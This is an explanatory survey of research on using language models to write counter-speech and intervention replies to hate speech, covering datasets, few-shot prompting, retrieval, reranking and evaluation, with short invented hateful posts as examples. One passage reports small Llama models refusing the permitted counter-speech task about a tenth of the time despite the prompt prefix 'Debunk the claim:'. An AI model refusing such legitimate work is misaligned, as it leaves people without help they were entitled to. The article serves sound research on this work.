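# Generating counter-speech and intervention responses to hateful content from few examples

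## What are counter-speech and intervention responses meant to achieve?

Counter-speech is a non-hateful reply that opposes hate speech and leaves the original post up. Charities train staff and volunteers to write it, usually as an alternative to deleting posts or suspending accounts. Writing replies by hand is slow and tiring, so researchers want language models to draft them. When Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues collected replies from three anti-hate organisations for *CONAN* (2019), each reply took about eight minutes, and writers in an earlier pilot session were worn out after three hours. Good examples are also scarce, so researchers want models that can learn from only a few.

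Hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people for a group identity such as religion, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, but definitions differ in what they cover. *Towards Automatic Generation of Messages Countering Online Hate Speech and Microaggressions* (Ashida and Komachi, 2022) uses the United Nations definition, which covers "pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are. *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (Qian, Bethke and colleagues, 2019) gave its annotators Facebook's definition, which required "a direct attack" on people for a protected characteristic. A sneering joke could meet the UN definition but not Facebook's. The law also varies by country. According to *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026), the United States protects hate speech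 as free speech, while many countries reserve the term for speech against minorities that incites violence or unrest.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as counter-speech. According to *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024), the most common definition is a non-aggressive reply that relies on evidence, argument or another point of view. Other definitions include any reply that opposes the hate. The choice of definition affects what data a model learns from. For *Thou Shalt Not Hate* (2018), Mathew, Saha and colleagues collected 6,898 YouTube comments that opposed hateful videos, and their annotators marked about 40 percent of them as hostile. A model trained on those comments would learn to insult people, so work on generation mostly uses the narrower, non-hateful definition, sometimes under the name "counter-narrative".

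An intervention response is a generated message that explains why a hateful item is harmful or why the poster should not share it. Qian and colleagues introduced "generative hate speech intervention" as a task for text conversations, and later work applies it mainly to memes.

Two invented examples show the difference between counter-speech and intervention responses. Someone writes in a neighbourhood group: "The Syrian families in our building are all thieves. Nobody should rent to them." A counter-speech reply might be: "Which family took what? You're blaming forty people for where they were born." Someone else is about to share a photograph of a crowded dinghy with the caption "Free housing tour". An intervention response might be: "This picture turns people in danger at sea into a joke about benefits. Please don't pass it on."

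### The strategies

The usual list of strategies comes from Susan Benesch of the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group in Washington, and her colleagues, who studied exchanges on Twitter between 2014 and 2016. They found eight. One is the use of images, which text generators leave aside. The other seven work, or should work, like this:

- Presenting facts corrects a false claim on which the hatred leans.
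- Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction discredits the author's position from within. Mathew and colleagues expect the author either to rationalise or, if persuadable, to avoid the contradiction in future.
- Warning of consequences reminds the author that employers and relatives can read the post, that the platform may suspend the account, or that words can lead to harm. The hope is a retraction.
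- Affiliation claims common ground with the author ("I vote the same way you do, but...") or with the people under attack. It relies on the tendency to trust members of one's own group.
- Denouncing calls the speech hateful or racist. Authors who do not think of themselves as racist may back away from the label, and onlookers get help in interpreting the post.
- Humour lowers the temperature and draws attention to the reply.
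- Tone covers the manner of the whole message. A friendly tone can stop an exchange from escalating.

These seven types overlap. A denunciation can be polite or savage, so Mathew and colleagues split tone into positive and hostile. In *CONAN*, annotators gave more than half of the replies two labels, and their agreement was only moderate before they resolved their differences (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

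The sharpest dispute is over whether counter-speech should use facts. *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues, advises against hostility and also against fact-checking as a way to persuade the person who posted the hateful content, because people with entrenched views tend to fit new facts to the conclusion they already hold. *CrowdCounter* (2024), a dataset of 3,425 pairs, follows this advice and excludes factual replies as a type in its instructions to annotators. Yet the organisations behind *CONAN* have guidelines that tell staff to use credible evidence, and facts are the most frequent strategy in that dataset, with 38 percent of the labels in English and 47 percent in Italian.

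The two camps may have different readers in mind. Benesch and colleagues accept that a correction could help an uninformed audience, but they think the effect is hard to prove. Their evidence is a qualitative reading of Twitter, which can show that an apology followed a certain kind of reply but not how often that happens.

### Four goals and four audiences

*Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) defines counter-speech by what the writer intends: to stop the hate, reduce its impact or support its target. In *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) instead sort the purposes by audience, which is more useful for anyone writing a reply. A reply might lead the author of the hateful message to change, bystanders to reject the message, or the people under attack to feel less alone. Intervention responses can also stop hateful content before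 anyone else reads it.

The post about the Syrian families calls for a different reply in each case.

| Goal | A reply that suits it | A sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Change the author | "I've had things stolen from my hallway too, and it's maddening. But do you know it was one of these families?" | The author apologises, deletes the post or stops writing such posts |
| Influence bystanders | "There's no theft described here, only a nationality. Refusing someone a flat over that is discrimination." | Readers reject the claim, or join in with replies of their own |
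| Support the people attacked | "To the families in the building: you're our neighbours, and many of us are glad you're here." | The families feel safer and less isolated |
| Stop the post before publication | "This draft accuses every Syrian family of theft. If something went missing, you could describe that instead." | The author drops or rewrites the draft |

A reply that suits one goal can fail at another. The sympathetic opening might keep the author listening, but the families could read it as agreement with the accusation. The message of welcome gives the author no reason to reconsider. Before publication, a public denunciation has no bystanders to reach.

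Success is also easier to observe for some goals than for others. Benesch and colleagues concentrated on the person who posted the hateful content because an apology or a deletion is visible. But even these signs are ambiguous. When alumni of the University of Illinois warned students that employers could see their abusive tweets about the chancellor, many students deleted the tweets, but Benesch and colleagues do not know whether such warnings have a lasting effect on behaviour. They suspect that effects on the audience are larger and more common. Chung and colleagues report that counter-speakers usually write for bystanders, and that the most persuadable are people without firm opinions, whom campaigners call the "movable middle". Support for the people attacked is even harder to observe, since it may leave no public sign.

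The people who post offensive content also differ. Ashida and Komachi extend the task to microaggressions, everyday slights that people often commit without realising they have offended anyone. An explanation may be enough for such a person, but a committed extremist may be impossible to persuade, and a troll may enjoy the attention.

### Learning from a few examples

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it:

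P(next token | preceding text; Θ)

Here Θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The two ways to steer such a model towards counter-speech act on different parts of this expression.

Fine-tuning changes Θ. The researcher takes a dataset D of conversations c and replies r, and adjusts the weights to make the stored replies more probable. Qian and colleagues write the aim as maximising

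Σ log p(r | c), summed over all pairs (c, r) in D.

The stated purpose of the task is to reduce hate speech in a conversation, but the formula does not account for what happens after the reply. It rewards the model for writing what a particular person wrote.

In-context learning leaves the model's parameters Θ unchanged and changes only the text the model continues. This prompt contains an instruction, optionally some demonstrations, each pairing a hateful post with a good reply, and then the new post. If the demonstrations work, the model continues with a similar kind of reply. A prompt is zero-shot if it has no demonstrations, one-shot if it has one, and few-shot if it has several. For their few-shot prompt, Ashida and Komachi randomly drew one expert-written pair from each of five categories: antisemitism, homophobia, Islamophobia, misogyny and racism. This approach was appealing in 2022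 because it needed five pairs instead of thousands and required no training.

A refinement called demonstration retrieval selects demonstrations for each post based on their similarity to it. Evidence retrieval instead fetches documents or facts that the reply can use.

Papers often justify few-shot methods by calling the setting "low-resource", which can mean three things. The first is a shortage of labelled pairs. French has an enormous amount of written text, but the French part of *CONAN* covers only Islamophobia, so someone who wants French replies to misogyny has almost no examples to start from. The second is a shortage of text in the language itself, as with Amharic or Basque, so the model writes the language poorly whatever the prompt contains. The third is a shortage of computing power, which a small charity is likely to face.

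In-context learning helps most with missing pairs. It removes the cost of training, but a large model can still be expensive to run. It helps little with a language the model handles poorly. Missing pairs and missing languages often go together. Of the twenty datasets that Bonaldi and colleagues tabulated in 2024, fifteen are in English alone, and the rest add only French, Italian and Spanish.

### Where the examples come from

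The same few datasets supply most of the demonstrations used in prompts and most of the reference replies that researchers compare with a model's output to score it. Patterns in these datasets therefore affect both what the model writes and how it is scored.

To collect a large number of replies, Qian and colleagues used hate keywords to find conversations on ten Reddit forums and on Gab, a social network that many users joined after Twitter had blocked them. They paid 926 crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to mark the hateful comments and write replies of up to 140 characters. The workers produced 10,243 replies for Reddit and 31,487 for Gab. Removing duplicates leaves 7,641 and 21,747, so nearly 30 percent of the replies were repeats. A common approach was to point out the offensive word and tell the user to stop using it. Such replies are quick to write, which suits workers paid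 by the task, but they offer little training material for a model that should do more than scold.

*CONAN* has better writers but much narrower coverage. At least 111 staff and volunteers from organisations in Britain, France and Italy wrote 4,078 original pairs of hateful texts and replies (1,288 in English, 1,719 in French and 1,071 in Italian). Paraphrases of the hateful texts and translations into English brought the total above 15,000. All the pairs concern Islamophobia, and many of the hateful texts are artificial because trainers at the organisations wrote them as typical examples. There are also few distinct hateful texts. The French portion has only 50, with about 34 replies to each.

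Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, tried to cover many target groups without having experts write every pair. Their dataset, Multitarget-CONAN, has about 5,000 English pairs covering groups that include Jews, Muslims, migrants, women, LGBT+ people, disabled people and people of colour. Twenty experts from two organisations wrote the first 880 pairs. GPT-2, a small model by present standards, then generated new pairs, and three interns with two weeks of training accepted, edited or rejected them. The researchers retrained the model on everything accepted so far and repeated the cycle.

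In the first round, the reviewers accepted 1.5 percent of the model's pairs untouched and another 35.8 percent after changes, and rejected the rest. Three rounds later, they accepted 10.9 percent untouched and 50.1 percent after changes. Their edits were substantive. In one case, a reviewer had to change a claim that hate crimes had fallen into a statement that they had almost doubled. As the acceptance rate rose, the pairs became more repetitive with each round, and some target groups began to disappear. The pairs accepted untouched tended to be short and formulaic, along the lines of "you cannot say this about an entire religion".

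IntentCONAN, from 2023, adds a label for the intent of each reply. Its 6,831 replies, some relabelled from earlier data, fall under five intents: informative, denouncing, question, positive and humour. In *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) enlarged the dataset to 13,952 replies, with four replies to each of 3,488 hateful statements, one per intent. They dropped humour because humorous replies tended to be vague or offensive.

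This is the most convenient set for seeing several answers to one post, but its coverage is uneven, with 914 hateful statements about Muslims and 29 about Asian people. Hengle and colleagues also raised the average length from 26 to 41 tokens because they considered longer replies more comprehensive, which is an assumption about readers rather than a finding. Knowing a reply's intent still doesn't establish its goal, since a denunciation may be aimed at the author, at the onlookers or at nobody in particular.

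### What the methods take for granted

Few-shot generation relies on a handful of examples to convey the task. Five pairs of hateful posts and replies can show a model how long and polite a reply should be, and that it should disagree. They may not show whom the reply is for, since the datasets seldom record it. Bonaldi and colleagues report that models without specific instructions default to general strategies such as denouncing or correcting.

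Demonstration retrieval also assumes that the most similar examples help most, and similarity usually means similar topic or wording. But a frightened neighbour and a party activist can post the same words about the same group and need quite different answers.

Evidence retrieval assumes that facts persuade, which Benesch and colleagues doubt in the case of the author.

Scoring a reply by its closeness to a reference assumes that closer replies are better. One reason for caution is that a single hateful text can have dozens of acceptable answers. Another is that people may not want to use the reference reply itself. In *CONAN*, Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues asked annotators whether they would definitely use an expert's reply themselves. Annotators said yes 47 percent of the time when the expert shared their gender and 32 percent of the time otherwise. If most people would not send the replies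 that trained writers produce, a model can match the reference closely and still write something few would choose.

The last assumption is that results for human replies carry over to machine replies. Most of what researchers know about effects, including the results of field experiments on social media, comes from messages that people wrote, and several strategies seem to depend on a human author. The clearest case is affiliation, where a reply such as "As a Muslim, I found that hurtful" has force because the writer was hurt. A model that writes this on its own behalf is inventing both the identity and the hurt.

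## How does a language model write a reply from a few examples?

In most few-shot systems for text, the developer chooses the demonstrations, builds the prompt, has the model write one or more candidate replies, and picks one. The simplest systems use the same demonstrations for every post and keep the model's first reply. More elaborate systems retrieve new demonstrations for each post and generate many candidates.

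### Choosing the demonstrations

Ashida and Komachi used the same five pairs throughout. This costs almost nothing, but a post about disabled people then comes with no demonstration about disability. Demonstration retrieval tries to find closer matches. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system then compares the new post's vector u with the vector v of every stored post, using the cosine of the angle between them:

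cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. With vectors of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they are very similar, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The system keeps the k stored posts with the highest values, along with their replies.

*ParsCN* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) built a Persian dataset by retrieving the ten nearest of 600 post-reply pairs for each new post, and annotators then checked the matches by hand. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (Schmidt and Koch, 2026) describes a browser tool that suggests replies after retrieving the five nearest pairs in Multitarget-CONAN. Both systems rank pairs by how similar their posts are to the new post, so the quality of the stored reply does not affect the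 ranking. Schmidt and Koch did not test whether retrieval improves the suggestions or whether five is a good number of pairs.

A false statistic about Muslim crime and a slur comparing Muslims to animals are similar posts, but they can need different replies. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) describes FIRE, a system that tries to account for this. It uses a small embedding model trained to place posts together when they contain the same type of hate: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy theory, dehumanisation, or "non-factual" hate such as plain disgust. For a new post, FIRE averages the similarity of the k nearest examples within each type and gives the language model examples from the type with the highest average. If the nearest examples are of mixed types, FIRE supplies examples of the two most likely types, and the language model must choose one and justify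 the choice.

### Building the prompt

A bare prompt looks like this:

```
Write a short reply that opposes the post without insulting anyone.
[Optional: audience, strategy, length, background facts]

Post: [stored hateful post 1]
Reply: [stored good reply 1]

Post: [stored hateful post 2]
Reply: [stored good reply 2]

Post: [new hateful post]
Reply:
```

Systems differ mostly in the optional part. The Persian prompt sets a 50-word limit, defines six strategies, and labels each demonstration with its target group and strategy. Schmidt and Koch also include the user's own ideas and wording, and they rank the parts of the prompt in case of conflict, with safeguards and general guidelines first, the user's input second, and the retrieved demonstrations last.

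Small changes in wording can matter too. *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models* (Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie, 2026) put the words "Debunk the claim:" before each hateful post in the prompts for Meta's Llama models, but not in those for other models. The phrase was presumably meant to discourage refusals, but the smallest Llama model still refused about a tenth of the time.

### Sampling the candidates

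At each step the model gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how these scores become probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature (T) of 1, the model picks the first token 73 percent of the time. At T = 0.5 that rises to 88 percent, and at T = 1.2 it falls to 70 percent. Greedy search always picks the most likely token.

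Ashida and Komachi compared greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token, with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With the weak models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, nucleus sampling produced longer and more fluent replies, but they contained more invented claims and more often agreed with the hateful post, so Ashida and Komachi chose greedy search. For example, given a complaint about illegal immigrants, GPT-2 replied "You are a racist" with greedy search, but in one of the nucleus settings it wrote that the immigrants should be deported.

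By contrast, a system that generates many candidate replies and then selects one needs the candidates to vary, because choosing among nearly identical replies makes little difference.

### An early test with five demonstrations

Ashida and Komachi gave their five-pair prompt to GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (2.5 billion) and a 2022 version of GPT-3. The inputs were 306 hateful posts and 42 microaggressions. Three American crowd workers rated each reply for offensiveness (whether it would offend anyone, including the author of the post), stance (whether it agreed with the post or opposed it) and informativeness (whether it was specific or could have answered almost anything). They did not have to check whether the reply's claims were true.

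Ashida and Komachi counted a reply as valid if it was inoffensive, opposed the post and was informative, and as acceptable if it met only the first two conditions. GPT-3 did best on both hateful posts and microaggressions. GPT-Neo had the lowest share of valid replies to hateful posts, about 14.7 percent. Microaggressions were harder, and more than half of the replies from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were not even acceptable.

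The ratings of the weaker models' replies are also less reliable. Agreement between raters of GPT-3's replies to hateful posts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted like Cohen's kappa), was 0.72 for offensiveness, 0.76 for stance and 0.53 for informativeness. For the other two models, every value was between 0.28 and 0.38.

This study compares models rather than prompts, so it cannot show how much the five demonstrations contributed. The closest comparison is a short trial with a general chatbot prompt that contained a greeting but no counter-speech. When asked why bisexual people can't "just pick a side", GPT-2 produced a row of underscores and GPT-Neo produced four question marks. GPT-3 answered fluently but ended by leaving it to each individual to decide what to believe about bisexuality. For models of that period, demonstrations showed that the next line should be a reply and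 that it should disagree.

### Twenty candidates and a ranking

*HW-TSC at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more elaborate system, which Huawei's translation group entered in a 2025 competition for counter-speech in English, Italian, Spanish and Basque. The organisers supplied 396 training examples per language, each with a hateful post, some sentences of background knowledge and a reference reply. Another 100 examples per language were for development and 100 for testing.

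For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 candidate replies at a temperature of 1.2. Each came from a prompt with a different random set of demonstrations, which added variety beyond that from the temperature. The instructions required the reply to be relevant, to use key terms from the background knowledge verbatim, and to "closely mirror the expression, style, and length" of the demonstrations. The model also had to analyse the style and length of the demonstrations, then pick out the key points of the background knowledge, before writing its reply. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer.

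Lyu and colleagues tried two ways of selecting the best candidate. One was a trained scorer. They generated several replies for each training post and gave each reply r a quality score against the reference g:

S(r) = ROUGE-L(r, g) + BLEU(r, g) + BERTScore(r, g) + α · JudgeLM(r, g)

ROUGE-L and BLEU measure overlap in wording with the reference reply, and BERTScore measures closeness in meaning. JudgeLM is a language model trained to judge answers, and α sets the weight of its score. Lyu and colleagues used these scores to build 6,840 training pairs, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring reply, and trained a version of Llama 3 8B to give the better reply a higher score. The trained scorer takes only the post, the background knowledge and the candidate reply as input, so it can score replies to new posts, which have no reference reply. This version of the system therefore needs training,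 even though its generation step does not.

The other way was a tournament. JudgeLM compares two candidates at a time, and the system keeps a rating for each candidate with the Elo formula from chess. Before a comparison, the expected result for candidate A against candidate B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their current ratings. Afterwards the system updates A's rating:

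R_A′ = R_A + K (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K controls how much each result changes the ratings. Suppose A has a rating of 1500, B has 1600, and K is 32. Then E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, which raises it to 1520 and lowers B to 1580. If A loses, as expected, it loses only about 12 points. The first round pairs candidates at random, and later rounds mostly pair candidates with similar ratings. The candidate with the highest rating at the end becomes the reply.

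Elo uses comparisons efficiently, but its ratings can be no better than the judge. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports agreement barely above chance when AI judges compare pairs of replies, with a mean kappa of 0.05 to 0.08 depending on the prompt. More rounds can average out random errors but can't remove a consistent bias, and Lyu and colleagues themselves warn that AI judges tend to favour longer answers. In English, the replies that won the tournament were about a quarter longer than replies without reranking. They scored higher with JudgeLM but lower on ROUGE-L, while the trained scorer, whose training target included both measures, improved both.

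### What the ablations found

An ablation changes or removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Lyu and colleagues ran their ablations on the combined development examples from all four languages, first varying the number of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 5.9 | 71.1 | 41.9 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.7 | 41.1 |
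| 10 | 25.4 | 12.6 | 73.7 | 40.3 |
| 20 | 27.2 | 14.9 | 74.2 | 39.3 |
| 30 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 74.2 | 39.3 |
| 50 | 26.8 | 14.1 | 73.7 | 39.9 |

Going from one demonstration to ten raised ROUGE-L by almost seven points. The next ten added less than two, and after that the score stopped rising. Using twenty demonstrations also takes a lot of computation, because with 20 candidates per post, the model reads 400 demonstrations to produce one reply.

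Removing the step-by-step reasoning lowered ROUGE-L from 27.2 to 25.5. That reasoning included an analysis of the demonstrations' style and length, which would explain why it brought the replies closer to the references.

With 20 demonstrations, random choice scored 27.2 on ROUGE-L. Choosing the demonstrations whose hateful posts had the highest BERTScore against the new post scored 26.6, and choosing by embedding similarity scored 26.2. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the task benefits from varied examples and that similar ones narrow the range. The differences are small and come without error estimates, so they don't establish that random choice is better, but they do count against assuming that retrieving similar examples helps. The result may not carry over to shorter prompts, because 20 random examples will probably include a few relevant ones, while three or five are less likely to.

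### Do demonstrations teach how to counter hate?

These results fit the idea that the model learns from demonstrations what replies in this dataset look like, in which case any 20 would do. If it were learning how to answer a particular kind of hatred, demonstrations about similar posts should help more than random ones. Lyu and colleagues told the model to copy the style and length of the demonstrations, and ROUGE-L measures how much wording a reply shares with a reference from the same source, so the rise from 18.6 to 27.2 is good evidence of imitation. The ablations include no human ratings, so it is unknown whether the replies also became better answers.

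Research on other tasks has found something similar. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) describes a text classification experiment by Min and colleagues, in which replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones did little harm on several tasks. The models seemed to learn the format and the kind of text to expect, but much less about which label belonged to which input.

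A model sometimes copies an example's text as well as its style. Ashida and Komachi present a GPT-3 reply to a post about a "Muslim invasion" of London as an example of effective counter-speech, and their raters judged it inoffensive, opposed and informative. The reply repeats the fifth demonstration in the prompt word for word. That demonstration answered a post about immigrants, but it fits the new post well enough that a rater who had not seen the prompt could not tell it was copied. Rating replies one at a time will not detect this copying, so anyone testing a few-shot system should also compare its output with its demonstrations.

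Choosing the demonstrations is a moral matter as well as a technical one, because the model may imitate them. The reply in the third of the five pairs answers a call to burn mosques with "we need to close Radical mosques and to expel radical Muslims", before defending the rights of peaceful Muslims. It comes from an expert-written dataset and does oppose the post, but many readers would not want a model to imitate it.

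Some evidence suggests that examples can teach a model more than surface features. FIRE uses two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, without fine-tuning either. One analyses the post and the other writes the reply. Nath and colleagues found that the system both identified the type of hate and used the counter-strategy their scheme assigns to it 70 percent of the time with retrieved examples, and 60 percent without them. Adding the examples also made the replies less relevant by an embedding measure. But FIRE's examples contain much more information than ordinary pairs of posts and replies. They include the type of hate, the target group and an annotator's reasoning, so they show why a reply takes the form it does.

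Examples can also make a model follow instructions less closely. Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty (2025), in *Counterspeech the ultimate shield!*, asked GPT-4 for replies with a specified strategy and emotion. Adding examples raised its ROUGE-L score only from 0.145 to 0.149 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while its match with the requested strategy fell from 0.55 to 0.45 and its match with the requested emotion from 0.79 to 0.52. GPT-3.5's match with the requested strategy fell even more. The models may have followed the examples more closely than the instruction. An instruction such as "be informative" may be clearer than a few examples from which the model has to infer the same thing.

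Researchers could test whether the link between post and reply matters by shuffling the examples in the prompt so that each reply follows the wrong post. People would then rate the replies generated from the original and shuffled prompts without knowing which prompt produced them. If shuffling didn't lower the ratings, the model would be picking up style and length from the examples rather than how a reply answers a post.

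### Prompting against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can use thousands of pairs, while a prompt holds a few dozen at most. Nath and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they ran the same models on their own dataset of 4,784 pairs with no demonstrations, with five, with the single most similar example and its evidence, and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a lightweight method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. In the table, ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1, and "strategy match" is the share of replies with both the right type of hate and the matching strategy.

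| Model and measure | No demonstrations | Five | Retrieved example with evidence | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | 0.177 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strategy match | 22% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | 0.180 | 0.191 | 0.202 | 0.231 |
| Mistral 7B, strategy match | 20% | 36% | 41% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ROUGE-L | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.230 |
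| Qwen 2.5 7B, strategy match | 19% | 34% | 38% | 63% |

Five demonstrations barely changed the wording score but raised the strategy match by 10 to 16 points. Fine-tuning did far better on both. Some of that lead is expected, since a model trained on one group's replies and categories will naturally reproduce them. The retrieved example was supplied with evidence, so it is hard to say how much similarity contributed.

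Kumar and colleagues built HiPPrO from FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model with about 11 billion parameters, by training only 589,824 new numbers, about 0.005 percent of the total. These numbers form "prefixes", vectors that act like extra words in front of the input at every layer. Kumar and colleagues trained one set of prefixes for strategy, then added a second set to combine strategy with emotion. A final round of training made the reference reply more probable relative to the model's earlier reply to the same post. This round lowered the toxicity score from 0.111 to 0.087 and left the other scores almost unchanged.

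HiPPrO matched the requested strategy 93 percent of the time, far above GPT-4 with or without demonstrations. The classifier that measured this was trained on the same dataset as HiPPrO, which gives HiPPrO an advantage. In a human study of 30 responses, 35 raters also preferred HiPPrO to GPT-4 with demonstrations in 85 to 91 percent of comparisons, depending on the criterion. But Kumar and colleagues left GPT-4 without demonstrations out of the human study, although by their own measurements it followed the requested strategy and emotion better than GPT-4 with demonstrations.

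The ranking reversed a year later, when Nath and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on HiPPrO, asked 30 raters to compare FIRE with the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. FIRE won 86 to 93 percent of the comparisons, even though its ROUGE-L was lower (0.197 against 0.239). Its language models were not fine-tuned, but it had web evidence and a separate analysis step, which the fine-tuned model lacked. In both papers, the raters preferred the researchers' own system. Neither result shows whether training or prompting is better in general, because each winner had other advantages besides its training method.

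The case for prompting is stronger for organisations with little computing power. Muhammad and colleagues tested six models small enough to run on a laptop, from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, using 11,651 English pairs from four datasets. They compared prompting with zero, one and twenty demonstrations against fine-tuning with LoRA. On a composite of five automatic scores, prompting with one random demonstration scored highest and fine-tuning lowest. Average toxicity was 0.046 with no demonstrations, 0.052 with one, 0.075 with twenty and 0.098 after fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuned replies seemed confrontational, a tone the models may have learned from the training data.

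That ranking is fragile, because the prompt with no demonstrations came first when Muhammad and colleagues removed the two scores that compare a reply with a reference. The comparison also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, since limits on cloud storage restricted it to one pass through the data. The 54 human raters saw only the one-demonstration replies, so their ratings can't show which method people prefer, but they do show how much the choice of model matters. The raters called 81 percent of the replies from Llama 3.2 3B relevant and specific, against 16 percent for the smallest model, and judged that 37 percent of the smallest model's replies supported the hate speech. Choosing different demonstrations is unlikely to close a gap that large.

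### Do newer models still gain from demonstrations?

In 2024, Bonaldi and colleagues recommended few-shot prompting over prompts with one demonstration or none, because counter-speech is a very specific task. That was sensible advice for models that might answer a prompt with a row of underscores. Later models have been trained extensively to follow instructions, and many have probably been trained on a lot of counter-speech, so a demonstration gives them less new information.

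The broadest recent test used a different task. Dwivedi and Soni had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight demonstrations. They scored the results with F1, which balances missed items against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

- GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.84 with none to 0.90 with eight.
- Gemini Flash Lite rose from 0.89 to 0.92 with two.
- Llama 3.1 8B jumped from 0.53 to 0.86 with a single demonstration, then fell back to 0.55 with eight.
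- Llama 4 Scout scored 0.88 with none and did worse with any other number.
- Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 with none to 0.64 with two, and recovered only to 0.79 with five.

A scoring error partly explained the drop in an early version of the last result, because the software missed correct answers inside longer sentences. The drop remained after Dwivedi and Soni fixed the error. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) also reports mixed effects. Llama 3.1 8B and the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored lower in every condition that included demonstrations than they did without any, while Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 89 percent to almost 100 percent in its best condition.

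Sorting news is much more constrained than answering a hateful post, and a demonstration that interferes with a choice between four labels might not harm a paragraph of free text. The experiments also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. But they do give reason to check whether three or five demonstrations help before adding them. Schmidt and Koch supply five retrieved pairs for every reply to Llama 3.3 70B, which lost 12 points of F1 with five demonstrations on the news task. Their demonstrations may well help, but only a comparison with the same prompt without them would show it.

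## Do retrieved facts make replies better?

People generally prefer replies written with retrieved evidence, but their ratings don't show that the facts are right, and many hateful posts make no factual claim to correct. Researchers turned to evidence partly because language models can argue fluently from invented facts. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021) warned of "plausible but not necessarily true" arguments in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*, which presented the first complete system that grounds replies in outside documents. Later systems draw on sources ranging from Reddit comments to United Nations reports, and some work in Tamil and Malayalam.

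### How evidence retrieval works

The system first turns the hateful claim into a search query. It can use the post alone, but a message such as "And they get away with it every time" is useless without the messages before it. In *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026) tested the effect of including earlier messages, using fictitious dialogues about hateful misinformation that they produced with 23 fact-checkers and charity workers. With the best of three search methods, a correct passage appeared in the top ten results for 46 percent of hateful messages when the query was the latest message alone, and for 60 percent when it included the earlier conversation.

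The next step is the search. BM25, an older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding models compare meanings, using the same cosine measure as in demonstration retrieval, so they can match "migrants" with "asylum seekers". In the CATCH-ME tests, BM25 found a correct passage for at most 45 percent of messages.

The system then has to filter the results, because a passage can resemble a hateful post by agreeing with it. *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (2024) includes a training example in which someone demands proof that the Holocaust happened. Two of the four sentences of background text are titles of articles that deny it. The reply consists only of a useful sentence from the other two, which states that close to 100 witnesses testified at the Eichmann trial about their suffering.

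Finally, the language model receives the post and the remaining passages and writes the reply, often under an instruction to use no other facts.

Demonstration retrieval, as in the Persian system from Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, shows the model examples of good replies, while evidence retrieval gives it information to use in the reply. The model may take the wrong tone from a badly chosen example, but a badly chosen passage may put a wrong or irrelevant fact in front of the public.

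An invented example shows what the filter does. Someone posts: "The council gives every refugee family a free car. They live off the rest of us." A search for "council free car refugee family" returns two passages from the council's website:

- "The council has no scheme that gives cars to refugees. The car in a photo shared this week belongs to a charity that drives children to school."
- "Disabled residents can exchange their mobility allowance for a leased car. Last year 1,400 residents did so."

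Without a filter, the model might use both and reply, "Refugees don't get free cars. The council gave 1,400 cars to disabled residents." The passage about disabled residents is accurate, but the reply distorts it and gives the author a new group to resent. A filter that keeps only passages about what refugees receive would remove that passage. The model could then reply, "The car in that photo belongs to a charity that drives children to school. The council doesn't give cars to refugees." This reply still doesn't address the claim "They live off the rest of us."

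### Arguments from an online forum

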